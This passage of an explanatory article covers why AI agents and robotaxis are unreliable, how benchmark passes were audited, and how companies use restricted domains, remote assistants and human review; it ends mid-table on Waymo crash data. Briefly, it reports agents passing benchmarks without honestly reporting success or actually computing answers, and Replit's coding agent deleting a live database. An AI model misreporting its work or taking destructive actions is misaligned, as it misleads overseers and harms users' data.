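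Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result when rerun, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, and whether it had reported its success honestly. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four criteria. The standard is strict, since a pass is also rejected if the grader can't run offline. Mixed grades alone affected 20 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 68 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench.

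Small leads on a leaderboard also mean little, because the same model's score can vary from run to run. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555, or 0.9 percentage points. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study of 60,000 programming runs in which a score varied by up to six points depending on which run was chosen. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents compete in a simulated marketplace, differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in final net worth.

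### Randomness, ambiguous instructions and changing plans

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents give uneven results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. One agent, based on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time.

Randomness may explain some of the inconsistency, because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance. Among three small models, turning this randomness off raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Each model was still less likely to succeed on all three attempts than on a single attempt. Tiny differences on the computer can also change what an agent does. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's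 pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

Ambiguous instructions and changing plans were the other possible causes of uneven results. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success, and then also gave the agents a plan that they refined twice. In a separate test, after each failure, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and let the agent retry, up to five times. The table shows pass^3.

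| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Clarified instructions and a refined plan | 65% | 66% | 42% |
| Retries with feedback | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, so some of the apparent unreliability came from agents guessing differently each time about what the user wanted. Refined plans helped GPT-5 the most and did not help Claude. Kimi gained most from feedback, but feedback requires someone to supervise the agent, notice each failure and explain it. An agent can work unsupervised if the request is clarified beforehand, although the researchers had the advantage of being able to read the grading script when they did this.

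### When one success or one failure is enough

Uneven results are less of a problem if people can recognise the good ones and discard the rest. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five AI research papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent based on GPT-5 tried each task three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the older methods in one of its 15 runs.

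That one run also beat the human researchers' own method, scoring 0.589 against their 0.463 on a test of how well a method explains predictions from time series. But the agent averaged only 0.329 over its three runs at the task, below the 0.448 of the best older method. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and typical results. These models date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger.

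A research team might still be happy with the GPT-5 agent. Each run was limited to $10 in model fees, so 15 runs cost at most $150, and the grading program showed which one had worked.

An agent can do serious damage before anyone sees the result, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a live database in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an overall average would hide such rare disasters.

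The separate safety score does not fully solve the problem, because it is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, as does one that commits a severe violation in 2.5% of them. A severe violation, such as deleting a database, therefore counts only as much as four minor ones. The FAA's limits for aircraft failures, by contrast, become 100 times stricter at each level of severity.

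The newest models in the study broke the rules less often than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But each model made only 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in that test could still commit a severe violation in about 2.3% of similar tasks, or about 23 a day for a company that gives it 1,000 tasks a day.

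## How systems are deployed before they can be left alone

A company can change an AI system's job instead of waiting until the system is reliable enough for every case it might meet. Going without a checker is cheaper when the failure rate p is below c/L, where c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an uncaught error. The company can try to change any of these three numbers.

| Method | What it changes | How it fails |
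|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operating domain | Lowers p by excluding hard cases | A hard case turns up inside the domain |
| Hand uncertain cases to people | Lowers p on the cases the system keeps | The system is confident and wrong |
| Keep a person on call | Lowers c, because one person serves many machines | Too many requests arrive at once, or the system never asks |
| Make errors reversible | Lowers L | Nobody notices the error in time |
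| Check outputs automatically | Lowers c, and lowers the share of errors that get through | The check misses the same things as the system |

### Restricting the operating domain

An operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks to which a company restricts its system. If 1% of cases cause half of all failures, a company that refuses those cases halves its failure rate and loses only 1% of its business. To add a nine to its reliability, going from 99% to 99.9% for example, it would have to recognise in advance and refuse the cases that cause 90% of failures.

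Waymo kept its passengers off freeways until November 2025. In May 2026 it stopped freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, then began gradually restoring them in late July (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). On November 5, three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

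Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city, but it still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets. A restricted domain is useful partly because a company or regulator can suspend part of a service and keep the rest running. But the freeways were already inside the domain when construction began. A company can keep its cars out of snowy cities by leaving those cities out of its service area. A lane may close overnight, though, and then the car itself has to recognise that it should not be there.

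Recognising the problem may not be enough either. On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

### Handing over uncertain cases

Many systems give a confidence score with each output, so a company can accept the outputs with high scores and send the rest to staff for review. Suppose a system decides 1,000 refunds with 95% accuracy, which means 50 errors, and the 100 cases with the lowest scores go to staff. As in the earlier refund example, a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $200. Assume for now that the staff fix every error they receive.

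| | Confidence separates right from wrong well | Confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 cases passed to staff | 40 | 5 |
| Errors among the 900 cases kept | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy on the cases kept | 98.9% | 95% |
| Total cost of checks and errors | $2,200 | $9,200 |

If the scores are uninformative, using them to choose 100 cases for staff to check is no better than choosing at random, and the system is as unreliable on the rest as it was before. If the system is most confident when it is wrong, accuracy on the rest can fall. For example, if only two of the 50 errors are among the 100 cases passed on, accuracy on the remaining cases falls to 94.7%.

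Even good scores add only about two-thirds of a nine. Checking all 1,000 cases would cost $2,000, slightly less than the handover, because the system still fails on 1.1% of the cases it keeps, which is above the 1% threshold for refunds. The company should therefore hand over more cases. If the 200 least certain cases contain 46 of the errors, handing over all 200 lowers the total cost to $1,200.

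In general, the company should hand over any case whose own chance of error is above c/L. To do that, it needs scores that rank the cases correctly and are accurate as probabilities, or it won't know which score to use as the cutoff. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models on the GAIA benchmark were no better than older ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

The staff also get the hardest cases. If they decide 10 of the 100 wrongly, the well-separated system's total errors double from 10 to 20.

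### People on call for robotaxis

A robotaxi also hands hard cases to people, but it may have to do so in the middle of a street. In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that the industry has quietly given up on training cars for every rare situation and now relies on people to supply the missing common sense. He does not think robotaxis can currently operate without remote assistants, except in very restricted domains. He expects it will take at least a decade to cover enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, if that is possible at all.

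These assistants do not normally drive the cars, according to company letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo's agents answer questions from the car, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle. They can suggest a path, but the car's software decides whether to take it. A special team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. It can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though by February it had done so only in training. Tesla's staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

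About 70 Waymo agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet therefore drove roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent worked, compared with 20 for a driver at the wheel. If both earn $20 an hour, the agents cost 6 cents per mile driven, while a driver would cost $1.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). California's records include some of this information for Waymo. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped, or about one every 200 miles (4.9 per 1,000). Most of those stops were presumably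 harmless, so the rate is a poor measure of crash risk. Without remote staff, though, many cars would soon have been left stranded across the state.

Waymo told Markey that requests per mile were falling and would continue to fall. Hubbard found that stops per mile did not change between the second and third quarters. Stops per ride rose by about a fifth, because the cars drove many more miles without passengers. These figures cover only two quarters, and they leave out the many requests that never stop the car. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

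A safety driver costs the same whether or not anything goes wrong, while on-call staff mostly cost money when a car needs help. If California's rate applied to the whole fleet, Waymo would pay about $12 in wages per stop. If a stranded car costs $100 in towing and lost rides, the staff are worth keeping however rare the stops become, at least until there is too little work to fill a shift. Remote assistance may therefore last much longer than the safety driver did.

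### How remote assistance fails

Koopman lists four requirements for remote assistance to work. The car has to detect that it needs help, and it won't call for help if it mistakes wet concrete for ordinary road. The assistant then has to understand the scene, but a live camera view may not show the "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, the assistant's answer has to be right, because the car often can't check it.

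That last condition failed in Austin on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

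The car had done the right thing until it asked for help. Companies say that their software can reject dangerous advice, but here the software had asked precisely because it was unsure, so it had little basis for overruling the agent. Nobody was hurt. (Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so human judgement was not a very high standard that morning.)

Markey's office worries about Waymo's staff in the Philippines and the delay in their connection. The median delay each way is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter a lot if the staff were steering, but they give advice, and Koopman says an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. The Austin agent was in the United States, not the Philippines.

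A company can also have good assistants but too few to handle a surge in requests. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. So many asked at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some stalled robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that staff who help each car separately may struggle to untangle them.

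If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. But if 1,000 cars request help at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, so staffing for average demand is not enough. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue by returning some decisions to the software, which helps only if the software usually gets them right. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary. California has since set standards for remote staff and required driverless cars to leave emergency zones, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations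 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Tests and undo in software

Software companies have an easier time because many of their mistakes take little effort to find and reverse. They can run automatic tests on a change before anyone uses it, release it to a few users first, and restore the old version if something breaks.

Suppose having a person review a change costs $20, and a bug that reaches users costs $10,000. An AI agent then has to get all but one change in 500 right before the company can skip the review. If the company can restore the old version within minutes, the same bug might cost only $200, and the threshold falls to one wrong change in ten, even though the agent is no more reliable.

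Human review probably helps explain why AI-written code spread so quickly. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers review this code, according to Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase (Nolan, 2026). AI companies are not typical, though. In early 2026, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI had written about 30% of their code, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*.

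METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Unless review time also grew eightfold, each line gets less human attention than it used to.

In October 2025, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, told NPR that every line of code should be reviewed (Michigan Public, 2025). By June 2026, he said the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Anthropic was using several Claude agents with different perspectives to review code together, and he said they "catch pretty much every bug" (Fortune, *Claude Code is writing all the code*, 2026).

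An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change at Anthropic, but a look back at past incidents on claude.ai found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cherny could still be nearly right, because those bugs had already slipped past the checks of the time and were probably harder to find than most. But they are also the bugs that matter, since they caused incidents, and catching a third of them adds less than a fifth of a nine of reliability.

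Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. If two reviewers each catch 90% of bugs, one bug in 100 gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they have the same blind spots. Two copies of one model may well share blind spots with each other and with the model that wrote the code, even if their instructions differ.

Undoing a change does not always repair the damage it caused. Restoring yesterday's program does not bring back customer records that today's program deleted, unless someone kept a copy of the data, and it cannot make a leaked password secret again.

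### Why supervisors miss rare failures

A person who checks 400 outputs a day will see 20 mistakes a day if the system fails on one output in 20, but only one mistake every five working weeks if it fails on one in 10,000. At the lower rate, approving everything without looking is the quickest way to do the job, and the approvals are nearly always right.

This can cancel out improvements in the system. In the earlier example, the system fails once in 1,000 uses and the supervisor catches 99 out of 100 failures, so one failure gets through in every 100,000 uses. If the system improves tenfold, to one failure in 10,000 uses, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 90% of failures, the rate of uncaught failures stays at one in 100,000. If the supervisor catches only half, it rises to one in 20,000, five times the original rate.

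Companies that employ remote assistants clearly expect their attention to lapse. Tesla told Markey that its operators' shifts include 7.5 hours of active work, with compulsory breaks, and that its software detects inattention. Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor, keeps interactions short and lets tired agents log out at any time. These precautions are only indirect evidence of lapses, because they don't show how often attention fails or how much the rules help. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain the wrong answer in Austin, so inattention is only one possible cause.

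Both companies audit samples of their assistants' work. An audit of answered requests can identify an assistant who makes mistakes, but it can't find cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't. When people check every output, a company could mix known errors into the real work. This would measure how many errors the checkers catch and give them something to find.

Waymo's arrangement avoids some of the boredom, because its agents respond to requests from the cars instead of watching cars that are nearly always fine. But a bored safety driver might still notice that the car is heading into a construction zone, while an on-call agent has no chance of noticing unless the car requests help.

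## Forecasts of driverless cars from 2012 to 2023

Google was forecasting public use of its self-driving cars well before Waymo settled on restricted areas and staff on call. On September 25, 2012, California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Prius to sign a law on testing driverless cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said there that people could "count on one hand" the years until they could experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). Chea's Associated Press report on the event, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), gave a looser forecast, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

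Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. The forecast was three years too early as the first report gave it, and correct as the second did. The first version was arguably right too if rides with a safety driver count, because Waymo began carrying selected passengers near Phoenix in 2017.

These forecasts are easier to score if we separate three kinds of claim. A claim about ability is that a car can make a certain kind of trip by itself. A claim about public service is that anyone in at least one place can buy a ride with nobody at the wheel. A claim about widespread use is that driverless cars provide a large share of rides or exist in very large numbers.

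| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People can experience the cars within five years | Public service | Three years late, in one metropolitan area |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Ability | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial use by 2021 | Public service | Missed |
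| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are autonomous within five years | Widespread use | Missed |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Private car ownership almost ends in major US cities by 2025 | Widespread use | Missed |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Ability | Missed |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in several big cities in 2019 | Public service | One city, in February 2022 |
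| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Widespread use | None in 2020 |

The public services that did arrive were two or three years late. At an investor event, General Motors promised a large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019 (Jenkins, 2017, *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*), and it expected deployment in "quarters, not years" (The Star, 2017, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*). Its driverless unit, Cruise, opened a service in San Francisco in February 2022 (Vanian, 2022, *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear*). Waymo had planned to start a driverless service before the end of 2018 (Los Angeles Times, 2019) but missed that date by almost two years.

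Ford had promised driverless cars only for ride services within restricted areas, which should have made the promise easier to keep. Motor Authority reports that by 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, thought the industry might have overestimated how soon the cars would arrive.

Forecasts of widespread use were far too optimistic. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer expected driverless fleets to provide most Lyft rides nationwide by 2021, and Lyft's slides projected a billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025. According to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo's service near Phoenix had about 1,500 paying users in early 2020, and most of its cars still carried a safety driver.

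Everyone in the table spoke for a company that stood to gain from an early date, so these forecasts are not a fair sample of expert opinion. Independent analysts often made forecasts for dates too far off to check yet. BloombergNEF, a research firm, expected 27 million robotaxis worldwide by 2040, according to Claims Journal.

### Musk's three steps

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis would have been more plausible if the technology had worked, because customers would have added cars they already owned and Tesla would not have needed to build a new fleet. His claim about widespread use therefore depended mostly on his claim that the cars would be able to drive themselves.

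According to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, Elon Musk divided the remaining work into three steps. He predicted that Tesla's cars would have every self-driving feature by the end of 2019 and would be reliable enough by the second quarter of 2020 that nobody in the car had to pay attention. He expected regulators in some places to start agreeing that the cars were that reliable by the end of 2020.

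The first step is roughly what a demonstration requires, and the second is unsupervised use. Musk allowed about six months between them. At Karpathy's pace of about two years per nine, six months would add a quarter of a nine, which cuts failures by 44%, so the plan could work only if the cars were already almost reliable enough for unsupervised use when the last feature was finished.

Musk knew that high average reliability was not enough. In a 2017 TED talk, he said that nobody should sleep in a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips, yet he thought people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. That forecast fitted poorly with his July 2016 estimate that worldwide regulatory approval would take about 6 billion miles of driving. Tesla's fleet was then collecting just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate it would have needed about 2,000 days, or until early 2022, although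 a growing fleet could have got there sooner.

### What the cars could do when the forecasts were made

Brin was fairly open about how much work remained. Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, he said in 2012, and "that's not good enough". The software also made the driver take over in construction zones, which irritated Brin so much that he asked for the car to drive through them itself. (Waymo's cars were still entering closed construction zones in 2026.)

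Google reported more than 300,000 miles of self-driving without an accident. But American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver has a 57% chance of covering 300,000 miles without one. Google's cars also had someone ready to take the wheel.

For later years, the main public record is California's count of disengagements, or takeovers. The table gives the average miles between them, using figures from Niedermeyer's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (2018), 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Claims Journal, and Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). Cruise's 2018 figure is calculated from its 134% improvement in 2019.

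| Year | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,300 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |

In three years, Waymo improved about fivefold and Cruise about 22-fold. Cruise added a nine of reliability every 2.2 years, close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla, and had nearly caught up with Waymo. According to the Detroit News, Cruise reported no disengagements in the last three months of 2020. An investor with only these numbers might reasonably have preferred Cruise, but it lost its permits less than three years later.

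### Why takeover counts mislead

Companies had a lot of freedom in choosing which takeovers to report. In November 2017, reporters riding in Cruise's cars saw one stop behind a taco truck and another behind a bus. Each car stayed there until its safety driver steered around the obstacle, and a taxi without a driver would have remained stuck behind the taco truck. Niedermeyer found neither takeover in Cruise's report, apparently because a car has not officially failed while its software is still planning a maneuver.

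The opposite error, treating every takeover as a prevented crash, is also common. Safety drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other motorists or because they feel uneasy, and many of those takeovers prevent nothing. A published average of one takeover every 28,500 miles is therefore consistent with very different levels of safety. If 99 out of 100 takeovers were unnecessary, the car would have a serious failure only every 2.85 million miles. If every takeover prevented a crash, the car would otherwise have crashed about 18 times as often as an average driver, who has a reported crash every 526,000 miles.

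Location makes comparisons between companies even harder. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also drove in quieter suburbs. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, complained that the statistic pushed companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's project, worried that it also made safety drivers hesitate to take over, which is dangerous.

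Some of the most important driving did not count at all. Companies did not have to report tests in other states or in simulation, as the California DMV explained, so Waymo's work in Arizona was missing. Tesla's whole entry for 2019 was one 12-mile drive near its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. It took place in April, the month in which Musk forecast a million robotaxis. By the rule of three, 12 clean miles show only that the car probably fails less than once every four miles. (Tesla was learning from its customers' cars too, so it had more evidence than this.)

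Even changes in a single company's takeover rate can be misleading. Waymo's takeovers rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021, and its rate per mile nearly quadrupled, according to a copy of a news article on the site techyes. Waymo attributed the increase to a new vehicle. The 2020 rate was also based on only 21 takeovers, so it had a margin of error of about 43% from chance alone.

California dropped the reporting requirement in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

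### Tempe, Phoenix and San Francisco

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 370 feet away at 45 mph. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to Fortune (2019).

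NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and the system Uber used instead relied on the operator to intervene in this kind of emergency. Investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

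The crash is evidence that a supervisor can add much less reliability than a company assumes. It is often treated as a warning about rare situations, but it is weaker evidence for that because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, so this particular failure was fixable.

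The Associated Press' *GM's Cruise delays autonomous ride service beyond 2019* described the industry as "rushing headlong toward deployment" until the death, which forced companies to re-examine their safety. The death probably caused some of the delay, though General Motors did not abandon its 2019 target until 16 months later.

Waymo removed its safety drivers gradually. Its first ride on public roads without one was in Austin in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode in a small car with a top speed of 25 mph. In the summer of 2019, a few hundred selected riders near Phoenix began riding without safety drivers, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). In 2020, only 5–10% of the company's rides were driverless before it opened the service to everyone on October 8 (Waymo, 2020).

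The public service began five years after the first ride and covered just 50 square miles, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020). Waymo planned to bring back some safety drivers later that year to serve a larger area. Its cars had met the company's threshold for unsupervised use in one part of the Phoenix suburbs, but not yet in the surrounding area.

Cruise operated in San Francisco, a harder city for driverless cars. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian there while pulling over after a collision. This crash was much closer to an edge case than the one in Tempe, because pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions but dangerous when a person is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, citing the safety of the cars and the company's account of the crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise,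 closed the robotaxi business in 2024.

### Money, regulation and vehicle cost

Cruise raised $7.25 billion in the year before it announced that it would miss its 2019 date, according to White (2019), in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*, so a lack of money does not explain the delay. Money mattered more later. Ford and Volkswagen cut back in 2022 because they doubted that the business would be profitable, and General Motors eventually stopped funding Cruise. These decisions are hard to separate from reliability, because every extra year spent making a car safe enough adds a year of salaries without much revenue.

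Regulation slowed some plans. General Motors waited more than a year for a federal decision on cars without steering wheels, although it could have started a service using cars with ordinary controls. Arizona is a better test of whether regulation caused the delays, because it had few rules for driverless cars and the NTSB criticised the state's oversight as insufficient. Waymo still kept people at the wheel there long after its planned launch date. The pandemic interrupted Waymo's rides in 2020, but that was more than a year after the planned date.

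Vehicle cost is a good explanation for small fleets, but not for keeping safety drivers. In 2017, General Motors hoped to cut the cost of a ride from $2–3 a mile to well under $1 by 2025, partly by making its own lidar sensors. A safety driver's wages add about $1 a mile, so expensive cars give a company more reason to remove the driver. Yet in 2019, when Waymo was already charging passengers, it was still paying safety drivers on most rides.

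Reliability is the best remaining explanation for why the safety drivers stayed so long, although the companies may have lacked proof of reliability more than reliability itself. Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, said that the company needed many more test miles to reach the required performance and to validate it. General Motors had expected to drive a million test miles a month by early 2018. At that pace, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, showing that its cars matched the human death rate would take 23 years without a death, and showing that they matched the rate of reported injuries would take about four months without an injury. Even then, the record would reflect the car and its safety driver together, so Cruise would still have to estimate how many crashes the driver had prevented.

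## The robotaxi record from 2024 to 2026

Waymo's recent crash record covers only driving without a human driver, so it avoids the main problem with Cruise's test miles. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million such miles by the end of June 2026.

### The growth of the fleet

Waymo owns its cars and reports how many each recall affects, so its filings roughly indicate the size of its fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 cars with software from before November 7, 2024. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December 2025, covers 3,067. According to NHTSA (2026), a recall in May 2026 covered 3,791. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two in November 2026 covered 4,488. By this measure, the fleet nearly quadrupled in about two years.

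In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles a quarter, or about 1,000 miles a week each. They now provide more than half a million rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo usually opens service in a new city in stages, first to employees, then to people on a waiting list, then to everyone. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list had taken rides by August 4, when the service opened to the public.

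By the end of 2025, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, two of Waymo's older markets, accounted for 72% of the miles in its safety data. A good record there is weak evidence of how the cars will handle a winter in Denver, where Waymo was preparing to remove its safety drivers in July 2026.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat, so crash rates from those rides have the same problem as Cruise's. To compare Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese operators with Waymo, researchers would need each company's crashes and miles, separated by whether someone aboard could intervene. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has said he hopes other companies will follow Waymo in publishing detailed data.

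### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo reports that over the 270 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Both figures count crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo's online safety data includes its method for estimating the human crash rate. Its researchers start with police crash records and total miles driven in the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a county, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They then raise the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police, but make no such correction for serious crashes.

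Data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that federal rules require. These rules cover any contact that causes damage, so raw crash counts look alarming, but in 43% of the reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

The table gives the number of injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025.

| Area | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
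|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.98 | 0.58 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 7.47 | 0.77 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 2.50 | 0.90 | 64% |
| Austin | 3.34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| All four | 3.90 | 0.71 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in the four areas, but the human rate in San Francisco is nearly four times the rate in Phoenix. As a result, San Francisco accounts for about 400 of the 666 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles. If the true human rate there were half the estimate, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to just over 60%. For there to be no reduction, the estimated human rate across all four areas would have to be five and a half times the true rate.

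Waymo designed the comparison and benefits from the result, but the crash reports are public, and the company lists the ones it counted so that other researchers can check its work. Waymo's researchers also published an earlier version, covering 7.1 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo (2026) that the cars now drive enough miles for direct comparisons of crash rates. She thought the consistency of the results across cities supported the conclusions.

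Koopman objected to such records partly because a software update could make old miles irrelevant. Waymo's successive reports allow a rough check. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% both at the end of 2025 and in June 2026, after about 100 million more miles, so the new miles alone must also have shown a reduction of about 82%. An update that made the cars much more dangerous on city streets would have lowered that figure, unless Waymo had quickly withdrawn the update.

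Other limits are harder to remove. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi stops in a bad place and causes two other drivers to collide, because police data don't count vehicles that weren't hit either. The human average also includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so Waymo's cars may have a much smaller advantage over a sober and attentive driver.

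### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo also compares injury crashes by type. The next table gives some of the results up to December 2025.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | 96% |
| One vehicle alone | 46 | 2 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| With a motorcyclist | 31 | 6 | 81% |
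| One vehicle running into the back of another | 102 | 57 | 44% |

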